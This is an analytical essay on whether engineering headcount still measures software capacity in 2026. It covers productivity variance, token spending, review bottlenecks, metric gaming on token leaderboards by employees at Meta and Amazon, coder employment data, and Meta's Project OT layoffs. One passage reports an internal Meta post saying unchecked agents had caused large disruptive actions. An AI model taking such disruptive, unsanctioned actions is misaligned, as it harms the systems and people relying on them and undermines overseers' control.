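MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks over time. According to Woodruff, a simulation in Chen and Stratton's November paper has software output rising 57.8% by 2031 and then levelling off if review continues at its current pace, but rising 341.4%, to about 4.4 times today's output, if review speeds up as fast as coding. The larger increase requires review to become faster without becoming less careful. Shorter approval times can't confirm that, because approving everything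 unread would shorten them even more.

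## Why headcount predicted capacity, and what AI changes

A manager who plans by headcount expects the next 25 engineers to deliver about as much as the last 25. Before AI tools, this was usually reasonable because differences between strong and weak engineers largely averaged out within a group, companies spent similar amounts on each engineer's tools, and engineers' time was usually the scarcest part of the process. AI weakens all three conditions to different degrees.

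### Averaging over a team

If engineers' outputs vary independently, the typical error in predicting a team's output from its size is

relative error = CV / √n

where n is the number of people and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of individual output divided by its mean. Prechelt's timed tasks gave a CV of about 0.5, so a team of 25 typically differs from its expected output by 10% (0.5 divided by 5). If the CV were 3, the error would be 60%. A company would then need a department of 900 engineers to get the error back down to 10%.

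If output follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the gap between a top percentile and the median determines the CV, so we can check whether a CV of 3 is realistic. For example, Cursor users at the 99th percentile merge 15 times as many pull requests as the median user. That gives a spread of σ = ln 15 / 2.33, or 1.16, and a CV of √(e^(σ²) − 1), or 1.7.

| Evidence | Gap to the median | CV | Typical error for a team of 25 |
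|---|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks, before AI | not needed | 0.5 | 10% |
| Third Bit's ratio, 2022 | 3.7 times at the 90th percentile | 1.4 | 27% |
| Pull requests merged by Cursor users | 15 times at the 99th percentile | 1.7 | 34% |
| AI-written lines from Cursor users | 46 times at the 99th percentile | 3.7 | 75% |

Only the count of AI-written lines has a CV above 3, and that count is a weak measure of productivity. The CV for pull requests is not far above the 2022 figure. Cursor's users also work at thousands of companies, and the spread within one company is probably smaller.

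Survey answers suggest that AI has modestly widened the gap between engineers' output. In McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot*, based on a survey in the second quarter of 2026, about 80% of engineers reported that AI had made them roughly 3% more productive, while the top 20% reported an average gain of 55%. The assumption most favourable to the popular claim is that the engineers with the large gains were already the most productive fifth. In that case, a CV of 0.5 would rise to about 0.72, and the error for a team of 25 would rise from 10% to 14%. If the large gains fell on people at random, the CV would rise only to 0.54.

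Headcount is a less reliable measure of capacity for small teams. Suppose nine engineers produce 1 unit each and a tenth produces 5, for a total of 14. If one of the nine leaves, the team loses 1/14 of its output, or 7%. If the tenth leaves, it loses 5/14, or 36%. A plan based on headcount records a 10% loss either way. That is the average loss across many such teams if each engineer is equally likely to leave, but it is wrong for every individual departure. This team's CV is only 0.86, so the example doesn't depend on extreme differences.

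### AI spending as a second input

Headcount left out what companies spent on each engineer's tools, which mattered little while the amounts were small. According to DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which covers more than 500 organisations, the median organisation spent about $1,500 on AI in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly $44,000 in the second quarter of 2026. At the median, even an organisation with only 15 engineers would have spent $100 per engineer in the earlier quarter, but about $2,900 in the later one.

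Once spending per person differs widely, a better formula for capacity is

capacity = A × people × (AI spending per person)^b

Suppose two departments each have 500 engineers, and one spends 20 times as much on tokens as the other. Jellyfish's data gave values of b between 0.12 and 0.30, or 0.04 after a rough correction for heavy users already being ahead.

| b | Output of the department that spends more |
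|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.1 times |
| 0.12 | 1.4 times |
| 0.23 | 2.0 times |
| 0.30 | 2.5 times |

With b at 0.23, the department with the smaller token budget would need another 500 engineers to catch up. With b at 0.04, it would need about 60 more, and a planner could almost ignore the difference in spending. Headcount can therefore be a misleading measure of capacity even when returns on tokens are far below proportional, because token budgets differ much more than staff numbers do.

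*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code and a command-line version of Copilot in early 2026. The same engineer merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. Comparing engineers with themselves removes lasting differences in skill, role and team, but not differences between one person's weeks. The 50% is likely too high because engineers who used the tools on five days worked at least five days that week, while some weeks without any use may include holidays or days of meetings.

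Executives at the companies that spend the most on AI describe much larger effects. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as saying that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". If Bosworth is right, this engineer costs as much as two people and does the work of five to ten, but counts as one in headcount. The figure is one executive's estimate for his best engineer.

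Nicholas Arcolano of Jellyfish told WorkOS that headcount used to be the only constraint engineering leaders planned around, and that they now also have to plan for agents, tokens and money. The interviewer mentioned a conversation in which someone at Anthropic said its engineers each use roughly $50,000 of tokens a month. That is nearly a thousand times the $52 that the median developer used in Jellyfish's first-quarter data. Nobody has measured the returns on token spending across that range, so comparing capacity per engineer at Anthropic and at an ordinary company would be a guess.

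*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated teams of people and agents, and its results suggest that companies can't set one budget and leave it unchanged. The cheapest combination depended on many interacting factors, including how capable the agents were and how fast the team had to deliver. Teams without agents couldn't reach some delivery speeds, but agents were worth their cost only if they were capable enough. In most scenarios the people still cost more than the agents. With the most capable and cheapest agents, the best arrangement had developers spend a median of 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs, so a team could keep the same headcount while its members' work changed greatly.

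AI also makes it less clear whom to count. At the company that asked for twice as many pull requests, He and colleagues found no reliable difference in gains between seniority levels, but managers gained the most in percentage terms. Managers who start merging code again add capacity without increasing the engineering headcount.

### When other roles limit delivery

Using headcount to measure capacity also assumes that a company with more engineers could deliver more. The invented product group in the table has 20 engineers who write code, two product managers who decide what to build, and two operations engineers who release the changes and keep them running. In this example, AI doubles the speed of writing code but doesn't change the other work.

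| Changes the group could handle each month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 engineers, writing code | 40 | 80 |
| 2 product managers, choosing and specifying | 50 | 50 |
| 2 operations engineers, releasing | 44 | 44 |
| Changes delivered | 40 | 44 |

Before AI, two more engineers would have raised delivery by 10%. With AI, they would not raise it at all, and the group could lose nine of its 20 engineers and still write 44 changes a month. One more operations engineer would raise delivery to 50 changes a month, at which point the product managers would become the limit. Headcount still predicts capacity in this group, but the headcount that matters is in operations.

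Real groups are more flexible than this, since engineers can help with releases and agents can draft specifications. Where code review is the limit, the reviewers are mostly engineers who already know the code, so the number of experienced engineers still matters even if writing code takes almost no effort.

Arcolano sees the same pattern among Jellyfish's customers. He said companies were struggling to absorb a doubling of output, and that if their engineers became ten times as productive "they wouldn't know what to do with that capacity". DX's figures are consistent with this. Heavy AI users saved more than six hours a week by the second quarter of 2026, but the share of time that engineers spent on new features rather than maintenance stayed at 57% to 58% over the year. DX also describes a company where cutting unnecessary meetings raised the number of pull requests by about twice as much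 as AI did. One case proves little about companies in general, but it suggests that writing code may have been a small part of the delay even before AI.

A faster engineer can also take up colleagues' time. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, complained in September about "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that leave other people with more to review. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one practitioner likewise said that individual speed could slow down the whole project team.

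### The case for smaller teams

Brooks's argument about communication becomes stronger when each person produces more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sets out a simple model of why. The time that n people need for a project of 5,000 units of work, when agents multiply each person's work by k, comes out as

time = 5,000 / (k × n) + (0.5 + 0.1 × k) × n

The first part is the work itself, which shrinks as more people share it. The second is coordination, which grows with every added person. It grows faster with agents because each person produces more that the others have to fit together. The 0.1 × k represents this extra coordination. It is zero when nobody uses AI, which leaves 0.5 × n. The best team size is the n that minimizes the total.

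| Agents multiply each person's work by | Best team size | Time to finish | Labour used (team size × time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 84 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 18 | 55 | 1,000 |

In this model, a company that keeps all 100 people and gives them tenfold agents finishes the project later than it would have without AI, because the work takes 5 units of time and the coordination takes 150. The result depends heavily on the 0.1 in the formula. Without it, the best team for tenfold agents would have 32 people instead of 18 and would finish in 32 units of time instead of 55. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates from real teams.

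The model supports small teams, but it does not show that a company needs fewer engineers. Labour per project falls to a tenth, so 100 engineers in teams of 18 could finish about ten times as many projects as before, if the company has that many independent projects worth doing. With team size fixed, doubling the number of engineers still doubles the number of teams, so the company's total headcount still matters.

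Proponents in industry make this distinction too. In *1-Pizza Teams*, Kilo, which sells an AI coding tool, argues that teams shrink because each person does more, and warns against using the idea to justify cuts. The title refers to Amazon's old rule that two pizzas should be enough to feed a team. The post quotes a director who is renaming "2-pizza teams" and believes that, with AI, large teams only slow things down. Its main evidence is a field study at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. But teams with AI were better at producing the very best ideas, which is a reason to keep teams. The study was also about product ideas, which don't leave a shared codebase to maintain.

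There is little direct evidence from software. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) reports that teams of three or four could build and run AI workflows for real use, provided that they included someone from the business side. This finding comes from first-hand experience, mostly with new systems that few other teams depend on. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a one-person squad in an established company, notes that few earlier studies looked at one person directing a team of agents. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the tiny team with a swarm of agents as an unvalidated hypothesis. It predicts that the approach's success will depend on how reliable the agents are, how complex the system is, and how strictly regulators oversee it.

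### Output per engineer in small and large organisations

Small organisations have higher output per engineer than large ones. DX (2026) reports, in its summary of the second-quarter data, that organisations with 15 to 99 engineers merged about 2.2 pull requests per engineer a week, compared with 1.2 in those with 750 or more. A planner who used the small organisations' rate to predict a large one's output would overestimate it by about 83%.

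These figures also give a rough elasticity of output with respect to the number of engineers. Suppose a typical small organisation has 50 engineers and a typical large one has 1,000. The large one merges 1,200 pull requests a week and the small one 110, so 20 times the staff merges 10.9 times as many. The elasticity is ln 10.9 / ln 20, or about 0.80, which means output still grows more slowly than headcount. COCOMO gave 0.83 for software under tight constraints and 0.95 for familiar kinds, so the penalty for size in 2026 resembles the one planners used in 1981.

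AI may be making the penalty larger. Median output across all the organisations rose 37% in a year, from 1.42 to 1.94 pull requests per engineer a week. *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (Rossi and Reock, 2026) reports that the gains are concentrated among technology companies and organisations with fewer than 100 engineers, and that the gap is widening. Reock, who is DX's deputy chief technology officer, and Rossi expect the best teams to pull further ahead, because teams that invest in AI workflows benefit again each time the tools improve. But averages for whole size groups can't show whether the best teams within them are pulling ahead.

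Small organisations also pay more per developer for AI, since they lack the bargaining power to get discounts, yet they merge more pull requests per dollar. This may be because they have fewer people to coordinate, or because they tend to have newer code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output far more in recent repositories than in old ones. A startup may also merge a change after a quick look, where a bank would require two reviews and a security check. If so, part of the gap comes from less careful review, and pull requests per engineer overstate the startup's advantage in producing useful software.

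### What companies count instead

If headcount is a worse guide to capacity than before, companies need another measure. But Goodhart's law applies to the alternatives: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The clearest examples in 2026 involved token use.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's more than 85,000 employees by token use and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user accounted for 281 billion, or about 0.5%. Munis reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Its creator took the leaderboard down two days after The Information wrote about it.

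Munis estimates that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The real bill was probably much lower, because agents mostly reread stored text at a tenth of that price. With the mix of tokens in Jellyfish's data, the bill would come to about $175,000. The ranking doesn't measure what Meta got for the money.

Amazon had a similar leaderboard, Kirorank, which scored employees on their use of its Kiro platform. Some workers gave agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, and Amazon closed it in May. Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several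 still worried that managers were watching it. A usage measure can therefore become a target even if the company never announces it as one.

Token use can quickly stop tracking output once engineers are ranked by it. Suppose Ines uses 400 million tokens a month and finishes 40 tasks, while Paul uses 200 million and finishes 20. A manager could rank them correctly from token counts alone. Then the company publishes a leaderboard of token use, and Paul leaves an agent running overnight to summarise old documents that nobody will read. He reaches 600 million tokens and first place, but still finishes 20 tasks.

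Amazon responded in October with a public memo to its engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. He prefers to measure long-term outcomes, but concedes that these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. He also writes that the flawed metrics correlate well with the outputs that matter, and Amazon has kept them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the memo encourages managers to compare the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI users on their teams, to learn why some use it so little and whether the heaviest users' output has risen to match. This is a sensible use of the numbers, because it treats high token use as a reason to look at someone's work, not as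 proof that the work is good. But tokens and output would also correlate if the best engineers used more AI, as GitClear's data suggest they do.

The problem with **lines of code** as a measure is simpler, since an agent can produce as many as anyone asks for. By DX's count, AI wrote 52.7% of all code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% two quarters earlier. An engineer who replaces 500 repetitive lines with 50 clear ones improves the product but scores lower on this measure. One practitioner in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* compared code volume to a canary in a coal mine, useful as a warning but not as a goal.

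**Pull requests** are harder to inflate without doing any work, though an engineer can split one change into five. The company that asked for twice as many pull requests is a useful test because it made the count an explicit target. He and colleagues found that developers did not reach it merely by splitting their work. The added pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, and at most a fifth of the gain came from people working more days. With the target in place, however, reviewers read less of what they approved. Rossi and Reock report that the median pull request nearly doubled in size over the year in which the number per engineer rose 37%, so a pull request in 2026 does not represent the same amount of work as one in 2025.

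**Revenue per employee** avoids these problems because customers decide what the software is worth. But it depends on prices, sales staff and competitors as much as on engineering, and revenue responds slowly to changes in engineering. Suppose a company with 200 employees earns $100 million a year from subscriptions, or $500,000 per employee. If it dismisses 40 engineers, most customers will keep paying for months, so the figure rises at once to $625,000. Any effect on the product may take a year or more to change revenue.

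Revenue per employee also ignores the cost of AI. If the same company had instead replaced 40 engineers who cost $200,000 each with $8 million of tokens, its costs and revenue would be unchanged, but revenue per employee would still rise by 25%. Moving work to contractors has the same effect. A company that wants to know whether it has become more productive has to divide its output by the full cost of producing it, including salaries, contractors and tokens.

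## What has happened to engineering staff numbers

A company whose engineers each produce more can deliver the same software with fewer people, or more software with the same people. Which happens depends largely on how much more software customers want once it becomes cheaper.

### When higher output costs jobs

Suppose output per engineer rises by a factor A. Each unit of software then needs only 1/A of the labour it needed before, and if the company passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 1/A as well. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Purchases therefore grow to A^ε times their earlier level. Dividing this by the new output per engineer gives the staff needed, as a multiple of the old number:

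staff = A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

| Rise in output per engineer (A) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.88 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 2 times | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |

Staff numbers fall if ε is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. The effect grows with A, so a tenfold gain in output could eliminate two thirds of the jobs or triple their number. A has to be measured in finished software, so for the GitHub developers it would be 1.3, the gain in releases, rather than 17, the gain in lines of code.

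The formula overestimates staff numbers because it assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed. If engineers' pay makes up half the price and other costs don't change, a 1.3-fold gain in output per engineer lowers the price by only about 12%, and staff numbers grow only if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 2.1. If the company keeps the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall, and the company needs 23% fewer engineers to meet the same demand.

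Cash machines are a well-known example of how demand can protect jobs. They took over much of the work of bank tellers, but the number of tellers in the United States stayed roughly flat from about 1980. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that regulatory changes and cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more branches, each of which still needed some tellers. But tellers' share of the banking workforce fell. If it had stayed the same, their number would have grown dramatically.

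Demand can also run out. Bessen (2026), an economist at Boston University, notes in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a piece of cloth during the 19th century, but textile employment grew because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. By the mid-20th century people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts brought few new sales. Bessen thinks the same could happen to software if customers stopped wanting new or better products, or if companies could make software without any human labour.

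AI seems to be in the early stage that textiles once went through. *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), an article on Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that the company's Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that customers used so much more that revenue did not fall. A 40% price cut leaves revenue unchanged only if use rises by two thirds. Some of the extra use would have come anyway in a fast-growing market, so this is only loose evidence that ε is above 1.

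### Employment at firms that adopted AI

Chen and Stratton also counted staff in the firms they studied, using LinkedIn profiles for all employees and activity in Jellyfish's records for engineers. Neither number changed significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates in the August version of the paper rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff and of more than 13.8% in engineers.

The second limit is too loose to rule out much. The researchers later estimated that agents raised the number of finished issues by 13.7%. If these firms' customers had wanted no more software at all (an ε of zero), the firms would have needed about 12% fewer engineers, and the data are consistent with a fall of that size. The limit on total staff helps only a little, because losing 12% of engineers reduces total staff by 2.4% at a firm where a fifth of the staff are engineers. The results therefore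 exclude very large cuts at the typical firm, such as the loss of a third of its engineers, but are compatible with demand that hardly responds to price.

The record is longer for an older kind of AI. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify the tasks each firm's AI could do. Firms that want AI are often growing anyway, so the researchers needed differences in AI adoption that were unrelated to growth. They used the universities each firm had traditionally hired from. If those universities began to produce many graduates with AI skills, the firm could adopt AI more easily than a rival that recruited elsewhere.

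AI reduced demand for the work exposed to it. Within a firm, an occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed lost about 14.5% of its share of staff over five years. But occupations gained share when AI could do only a few of their tasks, leaving people more time for the rest. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people overall, which offset most of the loss.

Software engineers fit this second pattern if agents write the code and people still have to specify and review it. The pattern weakens as agents take over more of the other tasks. Hampole and colleagues' data also largely predate ChatGPT. The occupations that lost most were in business, finance and engineering, and their share of employment fell by nearly 2%.

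### Coders in the American economy

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied the number of "coders" across the United States. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of American workers, or nearly 6 million people. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards.

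A slowdown like this could mean that the industries that employ coders were doing badly. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept its proportion of coders constant. For example, if an industry employs 10,000 coders and its other jobs grow by 5%, the expected number of coders is 10,500. If the actual number is 10,200, the shortfall of 300 suggests that something affected coders but not their colleagues.

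By this method, annual growth in coder employment has been about 3 percentage points lower since ChatGPT's release than it would have been otherwise, or roughly 500,000 fewer jobs over three years. Crane and Soto repeated the test on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent change.

They do not conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders probably found other work, perhaps in jobs such as management that now use more of their coding skills. The result also depends on which occupations count as coding. With definitions about 25% narrower or wider, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Employers who expect AI to replace some work soon may also stop hiring before it does, so the shortfall does not prove that engineers had become more productive.

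Bessen's figures look much better for developers, though they cover a narrower group. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released. Productivity, which he measures as the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Output grew faster than productivity, at about 9.3% a year, so the industry needed more developers.

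If falling prices explained all the growth in demand, dividing the growth in output by the growth in productivity would give ε. The result is about 1.6 with the recent productivity figure and 2.4 with the older one. Both are probably too high, because people also buy more software when incomes rise or when smartphones and cloud computing create new uses for it. Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive because they cover only three years.

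The two papers can both be right. Crane and Soto's broad group of coders grew by 1% a year, or about 200,000 people in a little over three years. If software developers alone gained 400,000, the other coding occupations must have lost about 200,000. Bessen notes that the job title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades. Developers, whose work also includes design and talking to clients, have done better so far.

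### Cuts that companies attributed to AI

The layoffs that made headlines in 2026 are hard to match with these statistics. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) counts about 196,000 jobs cut that year by 23 October at technology companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), which is regularly updated, counts more than 170,000 employees affected by early October in layoffs where the company named AI or automation as a reason. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026) reports that American employers blamed AI for almost that many cuts in November. Much of the increase came from outside the technology industry, in consumer goods and insurance.

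These totals include salespeople, recruiters and support staff as well as engineers. Even if all 170,000 people on Duarte's list had been American coders, they would be about 3% of the coders in Crane and Soto's data. The number of coders was still growing, so Crane and Soto's shortfall consists mostly of jobs that companies never created, which layoff counts don't include.

Companies also have reasons to mention AI whether or not it caused the cut. Viktor Farcic, a software engineer who co-hosts the podcast DevOps Paradox, argues that a listed company can't announce layoffs without seeming to be in trouble, so it looks for a reason that sounds positive. He thinks AI is the current scapegoat, although he accepts that some companies really are replacing people with it.

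DevOps Paradox's *DOP 373* (2026) uses Cisco, which makes networking equipment, as its example. In May 2026 Cisco cut 4,000 jobs while reporting record revenue of $15.8 billion and a 35% rise in net income. Its chief executive described the cut as moving resources towards chips, optics, security and AI, and its finance chief told analysts that saving money was not the motive. The share price rose 16% in after-hours trading, though the record results alone may explain the rise.

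Cisco was therefore spending on AI products, which is different from needing fewer engineers because of AI tools. News reports often treat the two as the same. In August, Salesforce, which sells business software, cut another 133 jobs in California and Washington. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) paired the news with a remark by Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that he needed "less heads". A cut of 133 people is too small to show how many engineers a company of that size needs.

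Some companies reduce staff through buyouts, paying people to leave instead of dismissing them. In November, McIntyre (2026) described buyouts as spreading from Microsoft and Oracle to Google in *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs*. Buyouts are a poor way to shed the least productive engineers, because the people most likely to accept are often those who can easily find another job.

### Meta's plan for teams 60% smaller

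Meta provides the most detailed test of whether a large company can replace engineers with agents, because Katie Paul of Reuters obtained scores of its internal documents. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises her investigation. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation). Under the plan, agents would do much of the daily work, supervised by smaller groups of strong employees. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become pods of three to five people, all titled "builder".

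Meta planned two rounds of changes, in May and November. One human resources executive expected the cuts to match or exceed those of three years earlier, when the company shed about 25% of its staff. On the night of 19 May, a few hours before the first round, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week. The company confirmed that it had considered 60% cuts, but said these were only scenarios for certain teams and that it never meant to cut 60% of its whole staff.

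Meta's data show why the plan was premature. In June its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. The two figures cover different kinds of work, but the gap resembles the one between growth in lines of code and growth in releases on GitHub.

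A team that loses 60% of its people has to produce 2.5 times as much per person to maintain its output. If the 36% rise in features is a fair measure of the gain per person, Meta could have cut about 26% of the staff on those teams without delivering less than the year before. Even that figure is probably too high, because major technical and security incidents rose 40% over the year and the time people spent dealing with them rose 70%.

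Gergely Orosz reports that the layoffs took about 10% of the engineers, and that infrastructure and product teams lost another 20% to 30% of theirs to data labelling, the work of preparing examples for training AI models. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and struggled with their workload. Orosz blames the changes for low morale and a series of embarrassing outages. The reorganisation can't explain all of the trouble, though, because some of it came before the layoffs. Infrastructure teams reported signs of unreliability in March, and according to an internal post in April, unchecked agents had caused large disruptive actions.

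Meta has since retreated from parts of the plan. Paul and Babu (2026) report in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* that Zuckerberg admitted mistakes in a June memo and said the company would scale back its practice of giving managers more people to manage. One new unit reportedly had up to 50 people per manager. In July he told staff that progress in agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", though he still expected benefits within three to six months. He has also promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which cancels a further cut, but Meta did not say it would rehire the 8,000 people already laid off.

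### Hiring at the AI companies

The companies whose engineers use agents most have been hiring quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its headcount grew 5.6-fold while, by the company's account, code per engineer rose more than 45-fold. More than half of the new people joined in 2026, if the headcount of 2,500 that Crane and Soto took from press reports early that year is right.

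OpenAI grew from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 later that year, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* at the time. Crane and Soto estimated that it had around 4,000 by early 2026. AI companies like this are too small to make up for weak hiring elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people at the start of 2026, many of them not coders. Even six times that number, to allow for startups and the AI groups at larger companies, would be less than 2% of American coders.

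Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. 梁 calculates that the later figure is nearly three times Apple's and six times Microsoft's, and sees this as a sign that computing power is replacing labour.

The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because so much of its revenue goes on computing. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion. It spent $8.9 billion, or 55% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure, and $3.2 billion on personnel. If that 55% share held for the full year, revenue per employee after computing costs was about $3 million. Much of the computing also serves customers or trains models rather than helping Anthropic's engineers, so the ratio is a poor measure of those engineers' productivity.

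The hiring shows that a company can write 90% of its code with AI and still want several times as many people. But Anthropic's market was growing so fast that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. A company selling mature software to the same customers each year has no such growth in demand to use up the extra output.

### Over-hiring, interest rates or AI

Proponents of the popular claim that headcount no longer measures capacity cite layoffs at profitable companies as proof. Another explanation for the layoffs is that software companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting the mistake since. *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised this explanation in June while discussing cuts at Meta, Oracle, Robinhood and Walmart. Crane and Soto's figures for annual employment growth show how sharp the reversal was.

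| Employers | Before Covid | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.05% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |

Several things changed in 2022 besides the arrival of ChatGPT. Interest rates began to rise in March, which squeezed companies that had borrowed heavily. Spending moved away from online services as people returned to shops and restaurants, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. A change in American tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of research and development, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it.

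Taking the boom and the slump together, employment in the industries that rely most on coders was about where their pre-pandemic growth would predict, at least up to mid-2025. Over-hiring followed by a correction is therefore enough to explain the size of the industry.

It is less convincing as an explanation for the fall in coders' share of jobs within each industry, because higher interest rates should affect a company's accountants as well as its programmers. But if companies had over-hired programmers in particular, or if the tax change mainly affected programmers, Crane and Soto's method could not separate the resulting fall from an effect of AI.

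Neither explanation fully fits the timing. Job advertisements for software developers on Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, well before coding agents spread, and have been mostly flat since 2024. That pattern fits the explanation based on interest rates and over-hiring. But the gap between actual and expected coder employment widened mainly from the middle of 2024, when the correction should have been fading. Chen and Stratton found that the AI assistants of that period raised output only slightly, so if AI caused the gap, companies were probably acting on what they expected AI to do.

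A third explanation is that companies cut staff to help pay for AI, but Meta's layoffs would cover little of its spending. The company plans to invest at least $130 billion in AI chips and infrastructure in 2026. Even if each of the 8,000 people it dismissed had cost $500,000 a year, the saving would be $4 billion, about 3% of that sum. Layoffs on this scale can still reassure investors. Project OT also shows that at least one large company planned cuts because its managers believed agents could do the work, rather than just using AI as an excuse afterwards.

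That belief is about the average engineer's output. But headcount becomes misleading when companies of the same size differ greatly in what their people can do, and layoff totals don't measure those differences.

A little evidence on this point comes from Orosz, who spoke to teams at Meta whose key engineers had moved to data labelling, taking knowledge of the systems that nobody else had. In a plan based on headcount, each of these losses would have counted as one person.
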